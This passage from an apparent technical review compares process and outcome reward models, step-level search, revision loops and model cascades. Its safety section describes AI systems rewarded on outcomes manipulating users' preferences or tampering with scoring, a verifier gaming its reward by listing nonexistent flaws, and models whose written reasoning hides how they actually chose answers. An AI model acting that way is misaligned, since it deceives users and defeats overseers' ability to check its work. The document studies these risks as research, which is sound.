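| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM did best on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The ORM did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC. The individual exams are small, but the PRM's overall lead over the ORM is about 21 questions.

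### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of step labels. In their small experiment, a verifier trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as one trained on many outcome-labelled solutions, which matches what Uesato and colleagues found. The step-trained verifier did better when both had plenty of data. PRM800K has nearly 50 times as many labelled solutions as Uesato and colleagues had.

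This explanation is plausible, but the two papers also used different problems. GSM8K solutions are short, so a wrong final answer narrows down where the mistake could be. MATH solutions often have many more steps, so locating the error should help more. Neither paper varied solution length while keeping the number of labels fixed. Model size seems less important, since step labels also helped the small models, whose pretraining used about 200 times less compute.

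The papers also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues checked only whether the final answers were right, so their results don't show how often the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound. Uesato and colleagues did check the steps, but on too few solutions to tell which of the two verifiers was better.

### Other subjects

Later comparisons outside mathematics have been less favourable to PRMs. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested verifiers that had step labels for mathematics but only outcome labels for other tasks. The PRMs consistently beat the ORMs at choosing among 64 solutions to MATH500 problems. The 9-billion-weight PRM was also better than the ORM on programming problems (LiveCodeBench) but worse on science questions (GPQA), and the opposite was true of the 32-billion-weight PRM.

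Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They used the same base models to train an ORM and a PRM that gave scores directly, and an ORM and a PRM that wrote a critique first. For mathematics, they used the human labels in PRM800K. For the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, they used step labels from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

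In mathematics, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. The critique-writing versions did better still, with the ORM slightly ahead of the PRM. Across the 14 subjects, the direct ORM and PRM did about equally well, and the critique-writing PRM did worst. The critique-writing ORM did best both across those subjects and on GPQA. On medical and legal questions, it beat the critique-writing PRM with one generator and about matched it with another.

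Lee and colleagues suggest three reasons. The first is that a PRM's false alarms add up over a long solution. They prove that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the PRM makes some error at each step and that the ORM's total error has a limit, so it doesn't show that real ORMs handle long solutions well. But in the experiments, both PRMs got much worse relative to the ORMs as solutions got longer, which supports the idea.

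Another reason they give is that PRMs reject solutions that recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, about 15% of the total. The PRMs were especially bad at predicting that these answers were right. However, that group includes solutions like B, which never fix their mistake. A step checker should reject those solutions, so the test partly penalises PRMs for finding real errors.

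The remaining reason, and perhaps the most important, is label quality. Humans labelled the mathematics data but a model labelled the data for the other subjects, so the comparison changed both the subject and the labeller. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the labels in PRM800K, the direct PRM's performance dropped sharply.

The critique-writing PRM was less affected by flipped labels, but it learned mostly from short solutions. The researchers trained it only on critiques that matched the existing step labels, and this filter removed most of the long solutions. Using a stronger model to refine the labels, or relaxing the filter, kept more critiques but didn't improve the results.

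An ORM also needs the reasoning behind an answer to judge it well. When Lee and colleagues replaced a solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs became much less accurate. This fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that a verifier can learn about steps from outcome labels.

When problems come from many subjects and good step labels are not available, these results favour an ORM that writes critiques. In the MMLU-Pro tests, however, it took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as either direct verifier.

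### Newer verifiers

Fan and colleagues trained their TIPS verifier with reinforcement learning, which Lee and colleagues did not use for theirs. TIPS learns to check steps using only outcome labels, which makes the choice between judging steps and judging answers less clear-cut. Choosing among eight solutions to each problem, it averaged 73.3% across five mathematics sets, compared with 69.2% for a similar-sized PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels and 67.8% for a plain vote.

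Most of that lead came from letting the model reason before judging. The same model scored 72.8% with no verifier training, so the outcome-based training added only half a point. The training helped much more with finding wrong steps.

Developers can also use step labels and outcome labels together. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, adding outcome labels to a PRM's step labels raised its average best-of-N accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4% across six generators. The paper's own method of combining them reached 74.4%.

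Other work suggests that PRMs do poorly in new subjects because of what they learned, and that suitable training can help:

- *PRO-Step* (2026) tested PRMs on questions that a model answers by looking up documents. With best-of-N, a mathematics PRM and a general one got worse as the number of candidates grew to 128, and often did worse than a plain vote. They tended to accept plausible reasoning without checking it against the documents. A PRM trained for the task improved with more candidates when its scores weighted the votes.
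- *ContextPRM* (2025) trained a PRM to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, instead of whether it is correct by the standards of one subject. This improved accuracy in subjects outside mathematics.
- *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM for logical reasoning that beat a plain vote among eight solutions on average, for both families of generator it tested.

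These results show that PRMs can work outside mathematics, but not whether step labels are better than outcome labels there. Testing that would require a comparison with an equally well-trained ORM.

### What final answers can teach in theory

Outcome labels can contain information about individual steps even when nobody has judged them. Suppose a solution can start with step A or B and then continue with step C. If A followed by C gets a reward of 2, and B followed by C gets 1, then A must be worth 1 more than B.

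Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a theorem about reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. A learner sees n attempts of H steps each, with only the total reward for each attempt. It looks for a function r that assigns a reward to every step so that the totals match as closely as possible. With high probability, the error when it uses this function to estimate the average reward of a new strategy is at most a constant times

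H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new strategy. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new strategy takes a step in a situation to how often the data include that step there. Doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as much data for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are not fundamentally much worse than step labels, and that any large gap in practice probably comes from the training methods.

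Two assumptions limit what this means for language models. One is that different attempts pass through the same situations. In a board game, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, but when a language model writes a solution, its situation is the whole text so far, which almost never repeats. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C must then be based on whole solutions instead of single steps. If each of ten steps in the data is an even choice between two options, and the new strategy always picks the same one, the ratio is 2 for a single step but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the whole sequence.

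This problem is smaller when the generator stays fixed. Best-of-N makes a solution at most N times as likely, so the ratio for whole solutions cannot exceed N, however long they are. The training problems must still resemble those the system will face.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards for individual steps add up to the total. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when rewards do add up, using outcome labels instead of step labels increases the amount of data needed by a factor of H. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, the amount needed can grow in proportion to 2^H.

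In a 20-step task with two options at each step, only one of which is right, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Nearly every outcome label is "failed", so it gives almost no information about any particular step, while step labels would reveal the right options after a few attempts. Ren and Xie's bound implies that, for 20 steps, a learner using outcome labels needs at least 262,144 labelled attempts in the worst case to get within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible success rate. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar gap when the learner can choose its own attempts.

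A mathematical proof is closer to this second case, because one wrong step can invalidate it. But these are worst-case results, and a trained generator usually does far better than random guessing. If it solves a fair share of its training problems, the outcome labels include many successes and are much more informative. This is why an ORM could learn so much about GSM8K steps despite those results.

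Jia and colleagues also prove that when labels come from completing partial solutions, rewarding each step by the progress it makes leads to the best strategy if the estimates are accurate. Rewarding it by the value it reaches can lead to a worse one. This supports Setlur and colleagues' preference for rewarding progress, at least for training a generator.

### The safety argument

Some researchers favour judging steps because they worry about what an AI system might learn to do if its developers reward it only for results, a concern largely separate from test scores. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both cite a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, "Supervise process, not outcomes", when discussing this concern.

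A measured result can differ from what people want. An answer key is a good measure for most mathematics problems, but other tasks rarely have one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction. The assistant could raise its ratings by helping people, or by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The next premise is that training on results encourages whatever raises the score, including methods that people wouldn't approve of or understand. In an extreme case, a system might tamper with the scoring itself. Developers can penalise the tampering they notice, but this leaves the kinds that are hardest to detect.

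Judging steps is supposed to weaken this incentive. If people reward each of the assistant's actions according to whether it seems reasonable at the time, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for an earlier action. The assistant could still influence the user, but training would not specifically favour actions for that effect. This works only if the judgments don't depend on later results, which rules out Monte Carlo labels because they depend on how the solution ends.

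People must also be able to tell good steps from bad ones. This can be a serious limitation, because measuring a result is often easier than understanding how to achieve it. For example, software can measure a computer chip's power use and area, but judging each decision in its layout takes detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues suggest that AI tools could help people make such judgments, but then the argument also depends on those tools being reliable.

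Finally, developers may be unwilling to use a safer method if it performs worse. Researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels have a negative alignment tax, because their PRM was both easier to interpret and better at choosing right answers.

Their experiments support this for competition mathematics with a large set of human labels. But they tested verifiers that select among solutions, and did not train a generator to follow the PRM's judgments. They also say the result may not extend beyond mathematics. In Lee and colleagues' tests on other subjects, the critique-writing ORM did better than either PRM, so a developer who insisted on step labels in those subjects might get lower accuracy.

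### Do the written steps show how the model reasons?

The safety argument also assumes that the written steps are related to how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that they may not be, because most of the computation happens inside the neural network. A model could write down a reason other than the one that led to its answer, and a PRM that reads only the text could approve every step without detecting the real reason.

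In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's answer can fail to match its written reasoning. They trained models to analyse several chess moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and then choose a move. They checked the estimates with a chess engine and measured how often the model chose the move it had rated most likely to win.

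They then trained one group of models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final move. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at finding the best move rose from 21.2% to 53.4%, but its average error in estimating the chance of winning also rose, from 31 to 45 percentage points. The share of positions in which its move matched its own estimates fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. The estimates therefore cannot fully explain the model's choices. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where training on answers alone improved accuracy but led to more arithmetic errors and contradictions in the steps.

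Defenders of step checking have a partial reply. When the researchers also rewarded accurate estimates and other checkable statements, Qwen3-8B found the best move 53.6% of the time and followed its own estimates 97.8% of the time. The reasoning can therefore stay accurate and consistent without any loss in performance. But the model might still choose a move by some other means and then write accurate estimates to match.

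A stronger safeguard is to build the system so that later steps have to rely on earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues mention modular systems, in which separate runs of a model can each handle one step. If a run sees only the text from the previous step, that text must contain all the information passed from one run to the next. But each run still does hidden computation, and the model could phrase a step so that it carries more information than a reader would notice.

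How much this matters depends on why someone is checking the steps. The validity of a proof, or of Solution A to the apple problem, doesn't depend on how the model came up with it, so a user who needs a sound derivation can judge the text on its own. But when an assistant recommends a medical treatment or a change to a company's security settings, people may read its reasoning to find out whether it has a hidden motive or relied on something it shouldn't have. A PRM's approval of the written steps is much weaker evidence about that than about whether the steps are valid.

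## Guiding and revising a solution while it is written

Best-of-N and weighted voting use a PRM only after the generator has finished its solutions. If a solution goes wrong in the second of ten steps, the generator still writes the remaining eight. A program can instead use the PRM while the generator is writing, dropping weak partial solutions and continuing from better ones. It can also send a verifier's critique back to the generator and prompt it for a corrected solution.

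In an early test of step-by-step selection in 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that reranking after every step gave results 1 to 2 percentage points worse than reranking whole solutions.

### Step-level beam search

The most common way to search with step scores is beam search. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used this version:

1. Sample N possible first steps.
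2. Score them with the PRM and keep the best N/M.
3. Sample M next steps from each partial solution that remains, which makes N candidates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then take a weighted vote among their answers.

Suppose the problem is to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 19, with N = 4 and M = 2. The scores below are made up.

| Candidate | Continues from | Step | Score |
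| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Problem | There are 10 odd numbers. | 0.8 |
| 1b | Problem | Pair them from the ends: 1 + 19 = 20, 3 + 17 = 20, and so on. | 0.7 |
| 1c | Problem | All the numbers from 1 to 19 add up to 190. | 0.6 |
| 1d | Problem | There are 9 odd numbers. | 0.3 |
| 2a | 1a | Their average is 10, so the sum is 10 × 10 = 100. | 0.9 |
| 2b | 1a | Their average is 9, so the sum is 10 × 9 = 90. | 0.2 |
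| 2c | 1b | There are 5 pairs, so the sum is 5 × 20 = 100. | 0.8 |
| 2d | 1b | There are 10 pairs, so the sum is 10 × 20 = 200. | 0.3 |

After the first round, the program keeps 1a and 1b. The second round completes four solutions, and 100 wins the vote with a total of 1.7, against 0.3 for 200 and 0.2 for 90. The generator has written eight steps, as many as four separate two-step solutions would take. The search also dropped 1c, which was correct and could have led to 100 by subtracting the even numbers, but this did no harm here because two other good routes remained.

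Which steps the search keeps depends on whether the PRM scores correctness or value. Statements 1a and 1c are both true, so a correctness score gives no reason to prefer 1a. A value score would be lower for 1c if the generator is more likely to make a mistake on the longer route.

Value scores seem adequate for steering. In beam search experiments with a small generator, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found that a scorer trained only on final answers was competitive, while a PRM trained on guessed step labels did much worse. The paper's method, which learns from both steps and outcomes, did best. With 12 continuations per partial solution, it beat the outcome-trained scorer by 4.9% on both test sets.

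The PRM must also suit the generator. Snell and colleagues first trained one on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4. When they used it with PaLM 2, even best-of-N easily found bad solutions that the PRM scored highly. They switched to Monte Carlo labels made with PaLM 2, so the scores guiding their search estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from each step.

### Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

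Lookahead search changes only how beam search scores a candidate. The generator continues the candidate for up to k more steps at temperature 0, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation becomes the candidate's score. This gives the PRM more evidence but takes about k + 1 times as much compute as beam search.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) differs more, because it can return to a partial solution that it left earlier. It stores the partial solutions in a tree and repeats four phases, which Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe as follows:

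1. Select: follow the tree from the problem to a partial solution that has scored well or has had few visits.
2. Expand: sample new next steps from it.
3. Roll out: have the generator finish the solution.
4. Update: score the finished solution and adjust the average score and visit count of every step on its path.

A common selection rule, given by Chen and colleagues, chooses the step with the highest value of

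Q + c · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the step's average score so far, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to the point before it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and N = 20. A step with an average of 0.7 after 15 visits gets 1.15, and one with an average of 0.5 after 5 visits gets 1.27. The search tries the second step next, although its average is lower.

In this form, MCTS uses PRM scores only for finished solutions, so it does not rely on early judgments. But every pass requires the generator to finish a solution, which takes a lot of compute for a reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) chose beam search as a compromise for long chains, because always taking the single best step could discard paths on which a useful change of strategy comes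 later, and MCTS required too much compute.

### How a search loses the right path

Beam search may permanently drop the only partial solution that can still lead to the right answer if the PRM scores it too low once. Best-of-N lets the generator finish that solution before the PRM compares it with the others.

These risks compound over a long solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps one partial solution at a time. If each step has at least a 5% chance of losing every workable path, the chance that one remains is at most 60% after ten steps and 36% after twenty. Keeping more partial solutions lowers the risk at each step but does not remove it.

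Sampling more candidates at each step can also lead to over-optimisation, as it does in best-of-N. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate when this outweighs the benefit. They assume that one of n candidates is right, that its true quality is Δ higher than the others', and that the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the right one gets no such bonus on average. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

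n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

If Δ equals σ, n̂ is less than 3, which allows almost no search. n̂ rises to 16 when Δ is 2.33σ and to 91 when Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. The estimate is conservative because beam search keeps several candidates and more than one may be right.

Dalal and colleagues tested three generators with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They used a search that kept k partial solutions at each step and sampled k continuations from each. With k = 4 and the Math-Shepherd PRM as the scorer, the search beat a single sample by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. Scoring by perplexity, which is higher when the generator assigns its own text a lower probability, gave no gain for one generator and lowered the scores of the others by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

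These results show that the scorer matters, but not that beam search is a good use of computation. The baseline was one sample, and a plain vote among samples might have gained as much with the same amount of computation. The researchers also stopped at k = 4, where each run on one subject already took about a week on a graphics processor, so they did not test whether a wider search would make results worse with the PRM.

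Joo and Klabjan propose keeping partial solutions that differ from each other. A PRM that overrates one line of argument probably overrates similar ones too, so a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set with the highest value of

(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, including each item with itself).

Suppose B = 0.5. Two nearly identical partial solutions with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 have a total similarity of about 4, so the pair's value is about 1.78 − 1.00 = 0.78. Two unrelated ones with scores of 0.90 and 0.75 have a total similarity of about 2, so that pair's value is about 1.65 − 0.71 = 0.94. The method therefore keeps the unrelated pair.

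With a small Qwen generator and a budget of 16 on MATH500, ordinary step-level beam search scored 72.4%, best-of-N 75.2% and maximin search 76.8%. With a budget of 64, they scored 76.6%, 76.8% and 78.8%. Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improves on beam search by an average of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains, and much of the average comes from AIME, where scores are so low that a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling. The gains of two to four percentage points over beam search on MATH500 are a better guide.

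### Difficulty and budget

The most influential comparison of these methods is by Snell and colleagues (2024). They tested PaLM 2 on the 500 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem, and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small compute budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

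The averages combined opposite trends at different difficulty levels. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. The generator already solved many of these problems, so more searching mostly raised the PRM's scores without making the solutions more accurate. Some of the resulting solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, because correct solutions were rarer and guidance helped the generator find them. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

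Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This also worked when the PRM estimated difficulty without an answer key. However, that estimate took 2,048 samples per problem, which the comparison did not count. Developers therefore could not have achieved this saving at the time, but the result shows how much they could save if estimating difficulty took little computation.

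The paper also asked whether it is better to train a larger model or to let a small one work longer. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, and answering takes about 2. A model 14 times larger multiplies both costs by 14. For the same total, the small model can use

14 + 3 · (14 − 1) / R

times its usual computation per answer, where R is the number of tokens it will write in use divided by the number it was trained on. At the three values that Snell and colleagues examined, 0.16, 0.79 and 22, this comes to about 258, 63 and 16 times. A model that answers few questions can afford a long search on each, while a heavily used one cannot.

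The small model with search or revision generally did better on easy and medium problems, and when R was low. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, and on a wider range of problems when R was high. The larger model gave only one answer per problem, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with a few samples and a vote. The comparison also matters less to a user who can already use a large trained model, because much of the small model's advantage comes from not having to train a large one.

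### Small models against much larger ones

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the exercise with newer open models and several PRMs. Using the search or selection method they judged best, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 75.6% on MATH500 and 30.0% on AIME 2024. The Llama model with 405 billion weights scored 71.4% and 23.3% with a single answer. The 1-billion-weight model also beat the 405-billion-weight model on MATH500, with 72.2%, but needed a budget of 512 and scored only 10.0% on AIME.

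The number of weights in these comparisons refers to the generator. The helper could be much larger, as in one experiment that paired a 7-billion-weight generator with a 72-billion-weight PRM. The gains also shrank as the generator improved:

| Generator | Single answer | Plain vote | Best search or selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
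| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

Beam search worked better than best-of-N for small generators but worse for the largest. The choice of PRM could reverse this. When Math-Shepherd or either of two RLHFlow PRMs guided an 8-billion-weight Llama generator, the results were even worse than a plain vote. One of the RLHFlow PRMs steered the generator towards short wrong answers, probably because it was trained on short solutions.

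The same paper includes an early comparison between searching with an outside PRM and training the generator to reason at length. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on R1's long chains of thought. With one answer per problem, it scored 92.4% on MATH500 and 63.3% on AIME 2024. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, helped by the 72-billion-weight PRM, scored 91.0% and 36.7%. On AIME, the harder test, the training helped far more than the search.

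Later comparisons with ordinary generators have given mixed results for search. Cinquin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen generator with the Qwen team's PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-eight averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9%, a plain vote 71.4% and MCTS 71.2%. Neither search differed from best-of-eight by a statistically significant amount, but both generated considerably more tokens. Coverage was 79.8%, so the generator often wrote correct solutions that the PRM did not pick.

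The PRM's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that drop is unavoidable, but it means a search has to start discarding partial solutions when the scores are least informative.

In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that MCTS was most effective when computation was plentiful and that best-of-N was more practical when it was scarce. The studies used different generators, PRMs and amounts of computation, which may explain the disagreement. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion weights and found that no method was consistently best (*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*).

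### Search with reasoning models

Reasoning models often correct themselves, so pruning after every paragraph could remove a chain just before the model fixes a mistake in it. A better design would evaluate chains later and less often.

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Gambit, a method that runs 256 chains at once and uses a small network to score the generator's hidden state at the end of each paragraph. At regular intervals, Gambit stops the 16 chains with the lowest average scores and starts 16 new ones from copies of the highest-scoring chains. It copies a chain only after 12,000 tokens, because earlier scores are too noisy. A weighted vote chooses the final answer.

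Starting from a good partial solution can greatly improve a generator's success rate. On one AIME problem, the generator succeeded in 6.2% of separate attempts and in 87.5% of 64 continuations from the highest-scoring half-finished chain. This was a favourable case, and according to the paper, committing to one chain can also produce confident wrong answers.

The full tests covered three reasoning models and five sets of problems. On average across the 15 combinations, Gambit beat a plain vote over 256 chains by 3.5 points and used about half as many tokens. The largest gain, from 50.8% to 65.0%, was for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on HMMT 2024.

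Much of the benefit came from discarding bad chains rather than copying good ones. STEP, an earlier method with the same scorer, stops weak chains without replacing them. It used about 40% fewer tokens than the vote. Gambit's average lead over STEP was only 1.4 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

Guided search can therefore still be worthwhile for reasoning models, mainly because it saves tokens when a developer would run hundreds of chains anyway. The evidence supports infrequent pruning with a scorer that reads the model's hidden states and uses very little compute, but it gives little reason to run a large text-reading PRM after every step. Step-level search can still help a small model without long reasoning on problems it solves occasionally, provided the PRM suits that model's solutions.

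### Sending criticism back to the generator

A search can only choose among the steps that the generator proposes, while a verify-and-revise loop gives the generator criticism it can use to write a new solution. The generator writes a solution, a verifier lists the problems it finds, and the generator writes another version with the previous solution and the criticism in its input. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more problems or the compute limit is reached.

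PRISM, a method from March 2026, runs such a loop without changing the model's weights. In its main tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote ten solutions to each problem. The same model, prompted to act as a PRM, then criticised the steps and gave each solution a score between 0 and 1. When a few solutions held most of the total weight, the program copied the better ones and dropped weaker ones, limiting the number of copies so that one solution could not dominate. The model then revised each solution using the criticism. After five rounds, the program chose the answer by a vote weighted by the scores.

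The program always accepts a revision that raises the score from s to s′. If the score falls, it accepts the revision with probability

(s′/s)^(1/0.8).

A rewrite that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4 has a 42% chance of being accepted, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.03 has about a 2% chance. This blocks most harmful rewrites but still lets the loop try some that look worse at first.

| Method, gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond, 120 questions | Estimated cost |
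| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 58.9% | 44.4% | 59.7% | $0.08 |
| Plain vote over ten | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Score-weighted vote, no revision | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Repeatedly combining solutions, no PRM | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

All of these gains over a single answer come from extra computation at answer time. Weighting the vote by PRM scores added almost nothing, so the improvement came from revision. It isn't clear how much the step scores helped with revision, because a method that had the model combine several solutions into a new one did about as well for less money. PRISM also cost nearly eight times as much as the ten-sample vote, which was not given an equal budget.

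### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined revision with extensive training. Their system writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so there is no final answer to vote on and no exact checker.

They first trained a verifier. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for predicting these scores. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and listing problems that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems were real. Using its judgments in training raised the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

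They then trained the generator to write a proof and assess it honestly. Leaving aside a check on the format, the reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-analysis).

A generator gets 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof that it rates as worthless with a correct explanation, and 1 for a perfect proof that it rates as perfect. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check. The researchers then ran many verifications of each proof and used the confirmed objections as new training labels. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds.

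All of that training changed the model's weights, and its effect is clearest when the model writes each proof in a single attempt. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national competition, the trained model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics, although DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

In one test, with its weights fixed at answer time, the model revised its proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist problems up to seven times, and their average score rose substantially. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring analyses in which it had found problems, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

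With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. Shao and colleagues did not report results with only the training or only the search, so it is unclear how much each contributed to these scores.

### Self-correction without an outside signal

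In the simplest loop, a user asks the model to check its own answer and correct any mistakes, without a separate verifier. Snell and colleagues describe this as largely ineffective for reasoning problems with the models of 2024, so they trained a model specifically to revise. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, preferably similar to the last wrong answer, so that the model would learn to edit instead of starting again.

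The trained model's answers improved on average with each revision, but it also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. During training, it had seen only wrong answers before a revision, so it had not learned when to leave an answer unchanged.

Revising correct answers into wrong ones does more harm as the generator gets better. If 40% of answers are right and revision spoils 38% of those, it must fix just over 25% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy the same. If 80% are right, accuracy falls even if revision fixes every wrong answer, because it spoils about 30 answers in every 100 and only 20 were wrong. Snell and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the versions and using a verifier or a vote to choose among them. This way, revising in sequence did slightly better than sampling the same number of separate answers.

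Shao and colleagues found a related weakness in late 2025. Before they trained their generator to assess itself, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, so it was worse at judging its work than at repairing it.

The signal can come from the same model that writes the solutions. PRISM and the final DeepSeek system each used one model as both generator and critic. Both made judging a separate task, considered many judgments or solutions, and had a rule for which versions to keep. The PRISM experiments also tested a simpler method that criticised and rewrote every solution in each round, with no score to stop a bad rewrite. A vote over its final solutions scored 84.4% on AIME 2025, up from 76.7% before revision, but 63.4% on GPQA Diamond, down from 65.8%. The loss is only about three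 questions out of 120, but the method used more than seven times as much computation.

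## Cascades from cheap models to expensive ones

Voting, reranking and search all spend extra computation on one generator, so they do little for problems that it almost never solves. A stronger model may solve them, but using it for every question is expensive. A cascade is a chain of models, cheapest first, in which a question moves on only if the current answer looks unreliable. With two models, it works as follows:

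1. The cheap model answers the question, once or several times.
2. A program computes a reliability signal, such as the share of samples that agree or a verifier's score.
3. If the signal reaches a threshold τ, the program returns the cheap model's answer. Otherwise it sends the question to the expensive model and returns that answer instead.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) distinguishes cascades from routing, which picks a model before any model has answered. A router runs only one model per question but has to guess the difficulty from the question alone. A cascade can use an actual answer as evidence, but every question it passes on needs a second set of answers, which adds cost and time.

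### Cost and accuracy

If the cheap model's answers and the check on them cost c₁ per question, the expensive model costs c₂, and the program passes on a share p of the questions, the average cost is

C = c₁ + p · c₂.

Suppose the cheap model writes five samples per question at 1 unit each, a call to the expensive model costs 20 units, and the program sends 30% of questions to the expensive model. The average cost per question is 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 units, compared with 20 for sending every question to the expensive model. If 95% of the answers kept from the cheap model are right and the expensive model gets 70% of its questions right, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%.

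The 70% is low because the expensive model receives mostly hard questions. These made-up counts for 1,000 questions complete the example.

| | Kept | Passed on | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Cheap model right | 665 | 95 | 760 |
| Expensive model right | 679 | 210 | 889 |
| Cascade right | 665 | 210 | 875 |

The cascade gives up 1.4 points of accuracy compared with the expensive model and saves 45% of the cost.

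If the signal is useless, the program in effect picks the 300 questions at random. The cost is still 11 units, but accuracy falls to 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 88.9%, or about 80%. To get back to 87.5%, the program would have to send 89% of the questions to the expensive model. That would cost 22.8 units, more than using the expensive model alone for every question.

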